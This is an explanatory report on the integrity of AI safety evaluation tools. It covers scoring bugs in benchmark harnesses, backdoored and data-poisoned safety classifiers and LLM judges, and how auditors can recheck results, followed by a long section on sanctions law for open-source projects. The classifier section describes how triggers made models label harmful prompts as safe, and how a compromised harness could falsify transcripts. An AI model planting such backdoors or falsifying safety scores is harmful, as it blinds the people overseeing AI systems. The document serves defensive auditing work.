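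Delays also hold back urgent security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default, but users still need a way to find out which updates are urgent. A reasonable compromise for a team running safety evaluations is to lock versions during a study, wait a few days before routine updates, and review security fixes separately.

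### The Scorecard for EleutherAI's harness

OpenSSF Scorecard scores a public repository's security practices out of 10 and combines the results into an overall score, giving more weight to the practices rated most important. EleutherAI's evaluation harness had an overall score of 5.8 on 11 August 2025, according to results collected by Ecosyste.ms, but that number is hard to interpret without the scores for individual practices.

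| Check | Score | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous automated jobs | 10 | No dangerous patterns |
| Known vulnerabilities | 10 | None |
| Binary files in the repository | 10 | None |
| Code review | 7 | 22 of 30 changes approved |
| Security policy | 0 | No policy file |
| Build dependencies pinned by hash | 0 | 0 of 23 |
| Limits on automated jobs' tokens | 0 | Three job files set no general limit |
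| Automated code analysis | 0 | 0 of 30 changes |
| Branch protection | – | Scorecard could not read the settings |
| Signed releases | – | No releases found on GitHub |

The perfect score for automated jobs is the most reassuring result given the 2026 attacks, because this check looks for patterns like the ones that let strangers' code into the Trivy and TanStack pipelines. However, it covers only patterns that Scorecard recognises, and TanStack's weakness came from an interaction between two jobs that looked separate.

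The harness was more exposed to an attack like the one on LiteLLM. Its jobs used 17 GitHub components and six pip installation commands, none of them pinned by hash. The publishing file called third-party components in two places. If an attacker had taken over one of those components and moved its tag, new code could have run during a release without any change to the harness's repository. Whether that code could have published a malicious version would depend on the permissions of the job that ran it.

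Other zeros are less alarming. Without a security policy explaining how to report a vulnerability privately, a researcher may waste time finding the right person or describe the problem in public, but a policy file doesn't stop anyone from stealing a token. The project got a zero for token limits because it relied on default settings, which might have been safe. Scorecard found no job that was explicitly given permission to write.

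Scorecard gives equal weight to having a security policy and to pinning build dependencies. By its formula, either a complete policy or pinning all 23 dependencies would have raised the harness's score from 5.8 to about 6.5. A buyer comparing only overall scores couldn't tell which a project had done, although pinning would protect far better against a compromised build component.

The review score may also be misleading. Scorecard found no approval for eight of the 30 changes it examined, but those eight may have been trivial edits by trusted maintainers, or reviewed somewhere that Scorecard doesn't check.

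The harness's branch protection settings could show whether those approvals were required or whether maintainers just usually gave them. Scorecard left its branch protection check out of the average because it lacked permission to see the settings. EleutherAI's administrators can see them and could tell users whether the rules also apply to administrators.

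## How a compromised tool can falsify a safety result

The attackers behind the malicious guardrails-ai release stole credentials, but anyone who can publish a safety tool can also change the results it gives. The change might be very small, since developers have accidentally moved scores by tens of percentage points with one setting or a few characters of code. These accidents are a good guide to what a deliberate change could do.

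### How a harness turns answers into a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, divide an evaluation into five stages and write the score of a model m as:

A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, and P turns its questions into prompts. I runs the model on the prompts, E extracts an answer from each response and scores it, and A combines the scores into one figure. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a mistake in the prompts reaches the final figure even if all the later code is correct.

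Researchers audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found faults at every stage. Each row below gives two scores for one model on the same questions.

| Model and benchmark | Implementation choice | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | Output limit of 5 tokens, or 16 | 0.3% or 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | Response must equal the stored answer, or only begin with it | 0.3% or 80.0% |
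| Gemma-4 on RedSage-Bench | Model writes an answer, or the code compares the probability of each option | 45.7% or 86.6% |
| Gemma-4 on part of CTI-Bench | Unreadable answers left out, or counted as wrong | 100% or 0.2% |

SecEval's limit of five tokens (a token is a word or part of one) was below the minimum GPT-5.4's provider allowed, so every request failed. The benchmark's code then searched the error messages for answers and occasionally found a matching letter. Gemma-4's perfect score came from only two answers, because the code couldn't read the other 998 and left them out. Neither of Gemma-4's CTI-Bench scores was fair. The model scored 70.9% under the researchers' standardised settings.

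Errors can also come from a benchmark's questions and prompts. An automated check found that the stored answer was wrong for 238 of 998 questions. The researchers had picked these questions because most models disagreed with the stored answer, so the rate across all questions is probably much lower. In another benchmark, CyberMetric, the prompt contained a placeholder to show the expected answer format. Four of the ten models copied the placeholder, continued the instructions or returned almost nothing.

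With standardised settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one benchmark's ranking. The same setting can help one model and hurt another because models format their answers differently. A maintainer reviewing a change to a harness therefore can't assume that it will affect every model equally just because the code treats them all the same way.

### Accidental errors in safety and capability scores

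A simple way to score a jailbreak is to search the answer for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none. However, an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to someone who wants to do harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated harmful requests without changing them, and the phrase check gave a success rate of 100%. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers against a rubric, and was 42% in an informal manual review.

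*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports about 60,000 evaluations of six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Using keywords to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a related experiment, removing the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats needed different scorers, so the change doesn't show that the models themselves became safer or less safe.

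Gringras also describes a scoring bug in a comparison of two frameworks for building AI agents. The scorer looked for a capital letter standing alone, so when a model began with "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as option I. One framework encouraged long answers and the other produced single letters, which led to a 48-point gap. After Gringras limited the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points.

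*Position* (2026) describes a worse fault in a harness for testing AI agents on machine-learning research. Two parts of the harness used different conventions for reporting failure, so it recorded every failed script as a success. The developers didn't catch this by running tests or inspecting the outputs. They found it only by investigating the database.

A faulty scorer can damage models too, because developers use scores to train them. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a training method for maths and code, found four defects in its own code scorer. The study had to drop some models from the analysis because training had rewarded them for programs that didn't solve the problem.

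Errors in the final stage can be harder to notice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Until March 2026, its code included a term that made the curves too shallow. METR (2026) reports that removing the term lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. The uncertainty in these estimates is often a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% error would have been within the expected range.

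Inspect has also had scoring faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists several fixes to the harness from October 2026. Two scorers gave full marks whenever simplifying the stored answer left it empty. Blank options in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options. When several requests to Hugging Face models ran at once, the harness could use the first request's model for all of them, so one model's answers could count towards another's score. The entries give no estimate of how many past results these faults changed.

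### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and 2025

In 2023, users noticed that the MMLU scores of Meta's LLaMA models were much lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test. The original program checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. HELM, from Stanford, had the model write a letter. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed by a few words.

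| Model | Original program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, and the other two programs ranked it below. Contributors then updated the harness to match the original.

The leaderboard later marked many correct answers wrong on a maths test because it required each model to finish with one exact sentence. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes switching to a better answer-reading program by changing three lines of code. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models, and their scores rose by an average of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, because its models usually put the answer in a mathematical box that the old code couldn't read.

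Neither test measured safety, but the 2025 fix shows that a reviewer might see little of a change that reorders a ranking. Such errors also spread when researchers reuse each other's code. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), which covers AI for identifying molecules, reports that undocumented default settings in shared components carried over into later projects and inflated their scores.

### Weights, policies and thresholds in safety classifiers

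In a typical safety classifier, the weights turn a text into a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The label policy defines what counts as harmful, and the threshold sets how high the score must be for the classifier to flag the text. Changing any of the three can change the result.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but flags more harmless ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, chose to miss as few harmful responses as it could. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), its combination of automated judges still passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At these rates, if 100 of a model's 1,000 responses were hazardous, the judges would flag about 84 of them and 341 safe ones, giving a measured unsafe rate of 42% instead of 10%. MLCommons warns users not to treat its rates as precise. It also grades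 each model against a fixed reference, which removes some of the error, but not any part that differs between models.

Tampering with the unreadable weights is harder to detect, because the classifier can behave normally most of the time. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the data used to train a toxicity classifier. When the trigger was present, the classifier labelled toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time according to the paper's summary, or about 83% according to its main text.

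The same researchers poisoned models that grade other models' answers. In the most severe case, the score of the attacker's model rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The attacker needed control over both the grader's training data and the model under test, so this threat is less likely than readers might assume from the size of the increase. Averaging the weights of two graders trained for different tasks reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero.

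*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the data used to update Meta's Llama Guard 4 made it miss up to 96% of jailbreaks or flag up to 100% of harmless messages in a chosen category.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models so that defenders could test ways of finding backdoors. For one group, they fine-tuned general chat models to label messages as safe or unsafe, with a trigger that changed "unsafe" to "safe". The table shows how often each model, with its strongest backdoor, labelled harmful prompts as safe.

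| Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 8% |

The backdoors barely changed the models' average scores on four general tests, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed them. Hughes and colleagues also tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This result is optimistic because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender wouldn't know to do. On one classifier, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, which made the real trigger impossible to pick out, although a defender would have seen that something was wrong with the model.

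### Converted models and recorded activations

An interpretability library first converts a model into a form it can work with, then records activations as the model runs. If the conversion goes wrong, researchers study a slightly different model from the one people use. The output comparisons in TransformerLens 3.0 help catch such errors.

A correct output doesn't prove that the recorded activations are correct. The library could save numbers from a neighbouring layer or attach them to the wrong prompt while the model ran correctly. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of internal harmfulness scores and jailbreaks, reports a mismatch of this kind in its own code. When an interrupted run restarted, the program counted its saved results and continued from that position in the list of prompts. But the list could have changed in the meantime, so some results ended up with the wrong prompts.

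Correcting the mistake changed five of 15 rows in a results table. Six results were significantly below chance both before and after the correction, but one dropped out and another replaced it. The researchers fixed the mistake by matching each result to its prompt by identifier instead of position. Any library that saves activations for later analysis needs a similar safeguard.

### Files that can run code

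Safety tools have to open files from other people, and some of these files can run code on the user's machine. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as it loads. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of them. Some benchmarks come with their own Python scripts, which normally run with all the user's permissions.

Inspect's October 2026 fixes include less obvious examples. Rescoring a log could import, and so run, the Python file listed in the log as its scorer. The file had to be on the user's machine already, but it could have arrived in the same folder as the log. This was a particular problem for auditors, who have to open other people's logs. Inspect could also unpack an archive whose contents the AI agent under test controlled, and do so on the user's own machine. UK AISI's list of fixes doesn't mention any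 attacks that used these flaws. Running evaluations on an isolated machine with only the credentials they need would limit the damage from similar flaws.

### How many answers an auditor should recheck

None of these cases documents deliberate falsification through a public safety tool. The scoring errors were accidents, and researchers poisoned the classifiers as experiments. But the cases don't rule it out, because a falsified score can look the same from outside as one caused by an ordinary bug. An auditor can still find a wrong verdict without knowing whether anyone intended it.

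Suppose a faulty scorer changes 2% of the verdicts in an evaluation. An auditor picks n answers at random and scores them again without using the suspect code. Each answer has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so the chance of finding at least one changed verdict is:

1 − 0.98^n

| Answers rechecked (n) | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 150 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

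In a sample of 150, the auditor would expect to find about three errors, enough to show that something is wrong but too few to measure the fault precisely.

The method works much less well when the errors are concentrated in a rare type of case. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 answers, of which 100 concern biological weapons, and the scorer gets 20 of those 100 wrong. The result for biological weapons could be off by 20 percentage points, but only 0.2% of all verdicts are wrong. A random sample of 150 answers would include one or two about biological weapons on average, and the chance of finding an error would fall to 26%. Sampling each important category separately is much more effective. Rechecking 15 of the biological-weapons answers would give a 97% chance of finding an error.

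No sample is large enough to reveal a fault that affects only a different model or depends on a trigger absent from the saved answers. The formula also assumes that the scorer makes no other errors. Judges as error-prone as those MLCommons used would get about 25 of 150 hazardous responses wrong anyway, so three more wouldn't stand out. The auditor could then compare the scorer's verdicts with those of an earlier, trusted version, since most of the usual errors would appear in both.

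### Checks on a finished result

Rechecking a result requires saved transcripts of the model's inputs and outputs. Berriche and colleagues recommend keeping raw outputs so that others can apply a corrected scorer without running the model again. UK AISI's Inspect saves logs by default. Gringras found the bug involving the word "I" by reading raw outputs side by side, after a statistical check of many alternative analyses had not revealed it.

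A transcript can be wrong too. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's harness shortened prompts that were too long for a model and recorded the results as complete. In October, Inspect's developers fixed a fault that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript and another that let an agent's later edits change messages already logged. Someone who compromised a harness could deliberately make it write a false transcript, so auditors should rerun some of the prompts behind an important result with separate software.

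Known-answer cases test the scorer directly, using responses whose correct verdict is already clear, such as a plain refusal, an empty response, an error message and an obviously harmful answer. Including an error message could have exposed the SecEval fault before anyone tested GPT-5.4. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* recommends including answers that should receive no credit. The paper's repaired scorer accepts a program only if a specific success message appears after the tests have run.

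Repairs need testing too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scorer that could read only 44% of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and marked the rest wrong. The researchers also introduced a new fault while repairing a different one. They now ask that scorers be able to read at least 95% of answers and that every scoring fix include a test that fails if the old bug returns. Such tests can also be faulty, and one of Inspect's October changes repaired a test that could never fail.

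Known-answer cases catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Comparing the results with those of a second, independently written scorer can reveal others, but someone has to read the answers that were scored differently, because both programs may be working as intended. *Rollout Cards* gives the example of a model that hedges on a multiple-choice question. OpenAI's simple-evals gives the answer no credit and Hugging Face's lighteval marks it wrong, while EleutherAI's harness would probably mark it correct because it uses probabilities instead of the written answer. Where possible, the second scorer should also have different maintainers and dependencies from the first. Inspect and EleutherAI's harness are not fully independent of each other in this way.

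Finally, published version numbers help users tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a label such as 3-A for every evaluation. The number goes up when a change could affect results, and the letter advances when a change affects only how people run the evaluation. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. MLE-Bench moved from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, partly because each attempt now had six minutes. A newer model tested on 4-B might beat an older model's 3-A score because it had more time. To compare the models fairly, the user has to run both on the same version.

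These labels depend on maintainers recognising that a change matters and reporting it honestly, and someone falsifying results wouldn't raise the version number. Recording the exact commit, as the Inspect Evals register does, lets others see which code produced a score. Before adopting an update, a team can also run the new scorer on its old transcripts. Since the answers in those transcripts are the same, the maintainers should be able to explain every changed verdict.

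## What sanctions law requires of an open-source project

A project can use code reviews, signatures and known-answer tests to check what its software does, but sanctions law depends on whom the project deals with. Even a perfect bug fix can cause legal trouble if it comes from an employee of a sanctioned bank. However, a list of sanctioned companies would not have helped against Jia Tan, whose real name and employer nobody knows.

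### Who has to obey US sanctions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US economic sanctions. The Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other projects, explains them for developers in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). US citizens and US-based organisations have to comply wherever they are. Foreigners may also have to comply if their dealings involve American goods, services or dollars.

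EleutherAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft are American organizations, so they must follow US sanctions. The UK government owns Inspect, but an American who reviews its pull requests must still follow US sanctions personally. GitHub is also an American company, so US sanctions can affect foreign projects hosted there.

OFAC's main list names Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), many of which are companies or other organisations. SDNs are "blocked", which means Americans must freeze any SDN property they hold and generally can't do business with them. The ban covers payments, trade, contracts, intellectual property and services. The Linux Foundation warns that helping an SDN's employee improve code could count as a service, even if no money changes hands.

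Other programmes cover an entire country or region, such as Iran or Crimea, and OFAC doesn't list everyone who lives there. They generally apply based on where people live or whom they work for. An Iranian citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian university isn't restricted because of their citizenship alone.

Civil liability is strict. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* explains that this means OFAC can find a violation without showing intent or knowledge. Criminal cases generally require a deliberate violation. Strict liability is awkward for open-source projects because a maintainer may know nothing about a contributor except a username. OFAC can consider an honest mistake when it sets a penalty, but the mistake is still a violation.

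### The 50 percent rule

OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is not on any sanctions list.

OFAC applies its 50% ownership test separately at each step in a chain of companies. In an example from its guidance, which Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces, a blocked person X owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. X's stake blocks A, and because A is now a blocked owner, its stake blocks B, even though X's economic interest in B is only 25%.

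The table adds three invented variations.

| Who owns what | Blocked persons' economic share of B | Is B blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% | No |
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 40% of B, and X owns another 10% of B directly | 30% | Yes |
| X owns 30% of B, and another blocked person owns 20% | 50% | Yes |

X's interest in B is almost twice as large in the second row as in the first, but B isn't blocked, because A isn't. A contributor from B might not know which row describes their employer. To find out, a maintainer would have to trace B's owners, then the owners of those owners, and so on, and company registers don't always make that possible.

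Since October 2026, searching only the SDN list can miss a company that OFAC has named. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) puts several Chinese investment funds on a non-SDN list, blocks all their property, and prohibits all transactions with them except importing goods. The Linux Foundation had told developers in 2025 that the prohibitions it described did not apply to OFAC's non-SDN lists, which are covered by the same search tool as the SDN list.

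The funds belong to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), the US also sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a startup founded by a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. MiraclePlus had given it seed money for a stake. An incubator typically takes small stakes in many companies, so other AI developers may have a blocked shareholder without being blocked themselves. A project that checks names should search all of OFAC's lists and read what each entry prohibits.

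### How the Linux Foundation reads the rules

OFAC has never clearly explained how sanctions apply to open-source development. The Linux Foundation acknowledged this in January 2025, and its guidance still contained the same statement in February 2026. In August, its *US OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration* was still based on the 2025 text. OFAC doesn't appear to have clarified the matter since. The foundation's advice is therefore one organisation's reading of the law. The foundation has good lawyers and a lot of experience, but also many corporate members who prefer to avoid legal risk.

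In 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and then explained what people could do with the service's public code. Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* reports that people could put the code online, discuss it and teach it, unless additional facts made this a violation. OFAC lifted the sanctions in 2025, so this guidance is evidence of how it views code, but not a rule for other cases.

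TURBOFAC's *OFAC MUL 367* identifies only one letter in which OFAC directly addresses US software known to be published. The letter dealt with giving such software to international organisations whose members probably included Cuba, Iran or Sudan. Even though the software was published, OFAC considered the risk that it would be passed on to an embargoed country. This suggests that publishing a program does not automatically exempt every later dealing from sanctions.

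#### Receiving a patch

Most US sanctions exempt "informational materials", such as books and films. The Linux Foundation believes OFAC generally puts open-source code in the same category. If so, a project may receive code that an SDN has already written.

Suppose an SDN's employee sends EleutherAI an unrequested fix for the earlier scoring error, in which a harness rejects "the pantry". A maintainer may read, test, rewrite and merge it. The employee may see that the project accepted it. But the maintainer shouldn't reply with "could you handle capital letters too?", because the exemption covers existing code, not new work the project requests. Explaining why the fix fails on another benchmark would also be risky, since this could count as a service to the SDN.

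Ordinary code review consists largely of such replies. Under the Linux Foundation's approach, a maintainer can't ask a stranger why a change is needed, which is one of the better ways to catch a bad one. A maintainer who can't ask should probably reject any change that isn't obvious or write the fix independently.

The guidance also doesn't address automated replies. GitHub may run a project's tests on a pull request and show the contributor what failed, and many projects now have an AI model comment on the code. A test report that everyone gets looks more like published information than a personal service, but detailed advice from an AI reviewer looks a lot like what the foundation tells human reviewers to avoid.

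#### Helping an SDN's products

A patch can also cause a problem because of what it does. The foundation's example is a driver that makes an SDN's processor work with the project's software. Even an unsolicited driver would probably be an issue, because it directly benefits the SDN's product.

For an evaluation harness, the nearest equivalent is a connector that lets users test models through an SDN's paid service. The connector could bring the SDN customers, whereas the "pantry" fix helps everyone equally. It would also let independent researchers check whether the SDN's model is dangerous, but the guidance makes no exception for such tests. A US project that wanted to support them would therefore need legal advice or a licence, which is OFAC's written permission for an otherwise prohibited activity.

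#### Contributions through someone else

An SDN can pay a developer in another country to send the driver, or an employee can resubmit a rejected patch from an anonymous account. The foundation says such resubmissions are common and advises treating the new patch like the old one. It also tells developers to understand other contributors' affiliations, but doesn't explain how much a volunteer must do to find them out. Its remark that sanctions problems are "not very common" in open source suggests that a project shouldn't investigate every contributor who submits a minor correction.

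#### Signing agreements and giving out roles

Some projects require a contributor licence agreement, a contract that permits the project to use a person's code. An American project can't sign one with an SDN, so the foundation recommends checking names against the SDN list as part of signing. A project without such agreements avoids this problem but still faces the others.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to closer relationships. An American organisation that ran a supervised volunteer programme like Arcadia Impact's for an SDN's staff would almost certainly be providing a service. Making someone a maintainer involves even more two-way work. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* reports that the Linux kernel's leaders removed eleven Russian developers from their roles in October 2024, a decision Linus Torvalds attributed to sanctions.

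### The Entity List and published code

The US Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control that restricts which American goods, software and technology people can send to a listed company, but doesn't generally stop them from dealing with it. It is easy to confuse with the SDN list because both name foreign companies that the government considers a threat.

Export controls generally don't apply to code that is already public, so anyone can publish a new version of a harness on PyPI even though companies on the Entity List can download it. OFAC's sanctions have no equally broad exemption for public technology. The Linux Foundation stresses that a company on the Entity List isn't subject to OFAC's sanctions unless OFAC has also listed it.

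Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, is on the Entity List. If its engineers sent a patch to an American safety tool, the maintainers could normally discuss it in public, provided Zhipu wasn't also blocked under OFAC's rules. In a private call about unpublished code, however, the maintainers might give Zhipu technology that the export rules control.

The rules also differ on subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, much as OFAC does for blocked persons, but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary isn't automatically covered, though projects and their lawyers may have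 to revisit this when the suspension ends.

### Rules for British and European projects

The UK and the EU have their own sanctions lists, which partly overlap with the American one. UK sanctions bind everyone in the UK, as well as British citizens and companies abroad, so they apply to the UK AI Security Institute and to Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains Inspect Evals. EU sanctions apply within the EU and to its citizens and companies elsewhere.

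The UK and EU both freeze a listed person's assets and forbid others from giving that person money or "economic resources", meaning assets that could be exchanged for money, goods or services. Free credits for running models in the cloud would probably count, while a comment on a pull request is less likely to. The UK and EU also restrict IT consultancy for businesses in Russia, even those that aren't listed. An unpaid reviewer isn't obviously a consultant, but a European project that gave a Russian company sustained technical help would have to consider these restrictions.

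UK sanctions extend to a company if a listed person owns more than 50% of it or controls it in some other way. In the earlier chain, X owns exactly half of A, so ownership alone wouldn't bring A under UK sanctions, though X might still control A by choosing its directors. Control also counts under EU guidance, whereas OFAC's 50 percent rule is based only on ownership.

Jurisdictions also treat honest mistakes differently. The EU's main asset-freeze law for Russia, Regulation 269/2014, protects people who didn't know and had no reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking it. Since June 2022, the UK has been able to fine people for breaching financial sanctions without proving that they knew. An international project can't adopt one country's rules for everyone, because British and American maintainers may have different obligations towards the same contributor.

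### Three cases for a safety tool

#### A patch from an SDN's employee

Suppose an engineer at a sanctioned Russian bank finds that a harness counts some refusals in Russian as harmful answers, and sends a patch. On the Linux Foundation's reading, an American maintainer can merge the patch without discussing it with the engineer. The maintainer can also ask a Russian speaker with no connection to the bank to check it. Writing the patch at home makes little difference, since the foundation specifically warns about an SDN's developers who claim to be acting as individuals.

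MERA, a benchmark for testing language models in Russian, is a real project close to this situation. Researchers connected to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, helped develop it, and its code builds on EleutherAI's harness. The US added Sberbank to the SDN list in April 2022. Whether a particular MERA developer works for a blocked company depends on who owns that developer's employer.

MERA's developers can copy the harness's public code without any help from EleutherAI, so using it doesn't create the problem that the foundation describes. The risk would begin if MERA's developers asked for help with a bug and an American maintainer worked through it with them. MERA shows how sanctioned organisations can benefit from a safety tool, but its use of the harness isn't evidence that anyone at Sberbank has contributed to it. Nor is MERA an example of a project removing a sanctioned contributor,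 as the kernel's leaders did.

#### A contributor who has left a sanctioned firm

Sanctions on an employer don't carry over to people who have left it. If a researcher used to work for an organisation on the US Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, isn't personally on a sanctions list, and lives and works somewhere without a country-wide programme, an American project can generally treat them like anyone else. Refusing them because of a past employer would go beyond what the law requires.

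The maintainer needs some reason to believe that the researcher has really left the firm. A new email address is weak evidence, especially if the first patch from it matches one that the project declined a month earlier. The researcher may also have become a contractor for the firm, which would make the work its indirect contribution.

The former employer may own the copyright in any code the researcher wrote while working there. The project might be able to accept that code as informational material, but it shouldn't ask the researcher to sign an agreement covering the employer's rights. Starting with code written after the researcher left avoids this ownership problem.

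#### A classifier from a Chinese company that isn't an SDN

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a realistic example. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The listing bars Alibaba from US defence contracts, but companies on the list can still do business in the US, which a Specially Designated National (SDN) generally can't.

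An American company can download Qwen3Guard, adapt it and discuss its errors with the Qwen Team as long as Alibaba isn't blocked under OFAC's rules. Sanctions law doesn't prohibit this simply because Alibaba is Chinese. The company may still have good reason to be cautious, since a classifier's weights can hide a backdoor, but that is a security question that needs technical evidence.

The answer would change if OFAC blocked Alibaba. Users might still be able to keep the copy they already had, but the Linux Foundation's guidance concerns source code, and it isn't clear that OFAC would treat model weights the same way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House Select Committee on China, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. A business that relied on such an agreement would be in a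 harder position than one using a model under an ordinary open licence.

### Procurement bans are not sanctions

Governments can also refuse to buy a product while leaving everyone else free to use it. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, signed in July, to remove DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. As Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains, the order is based on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to their national security systems.

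The order doesn't restrict private use. An American volunteer may still discuss a pull request with a DeepSeek engineer if no separate sanction applies. But a company that sells guardrails to a civilian agency would have to know whether any classifier in its product came from DeepSeek. An evaluation harness that can send questions to a DeepSeek model seems different from a product developed using one, though a cautious supplier might want the agency to confirm this.

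| Measure | Example | Discussing a patch with the company's staff | Using its published classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's SDN list | Sberbank (listed in 2022) | The Linux Foundation advises against it | Unclear for weights |
| Full blocking on a non-SDN list | MiraclePlus funds | Probably carries the same risk | Unclear for weights |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Zhipu | Generally allowed if the code is public | Generally allowed |
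| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba | Allowed | Allowed for ordinary private use |
| Homeland Security removal order | DeepSeek | Allowed | Allowed outside the agencies covered |

The table gives the effect for an American of each measure on its own. One company can be subject to several.

The House committees' November 2026 report could lead to more procurement bans. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' Republican chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. These are 2 of the 12 policy areas in which they want the government to act, and companies would not have to comply until Congress passed laws or agencies issued orders. The report's case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.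 Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which reviewed parts of the report, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairmen also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. This would help users of guardrail frameworks, which often combine classifiers from several companies. Anyone can adapt an open model and release it under a new name, so a buyer may not realise that a classifier started as Qwen or DeepSeek. But the list would be only as reliable as the information each developer passed on.

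The chairmen also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically. Government evaluators would need harnesses that support those models, and people who know how they work. A ban broad enough to exclude every tool that works with a Chinese model would hinder that testing.

### Compliance or an exemption

The practical argument for compliance is that the law applies whether or not maintainers agree to it. Under strict liability, a volunteer could be held personally responsible for a mistake. A project with American staff, donors or servers has a lot to lose by defying OFAC over one contributor.

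There is also a reasonable policy argument against OFAC exempting everything with an open licence. Sanctions are meant to deny a target useful services, and engineering help is among the most useful services an AI company can receive. Under such an exemption, a sanctioned company could publish its products' software and let American developers fix it for free. The foundation's driver example shows why a government might object even if all the code were public.

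The Linux Foundation follows the rules but wants governments to change them. It argues that many were written decades ago by people who never considered open collaboration. It cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, as a case where the open-source community persuaded regulators to add explicit exemptions.

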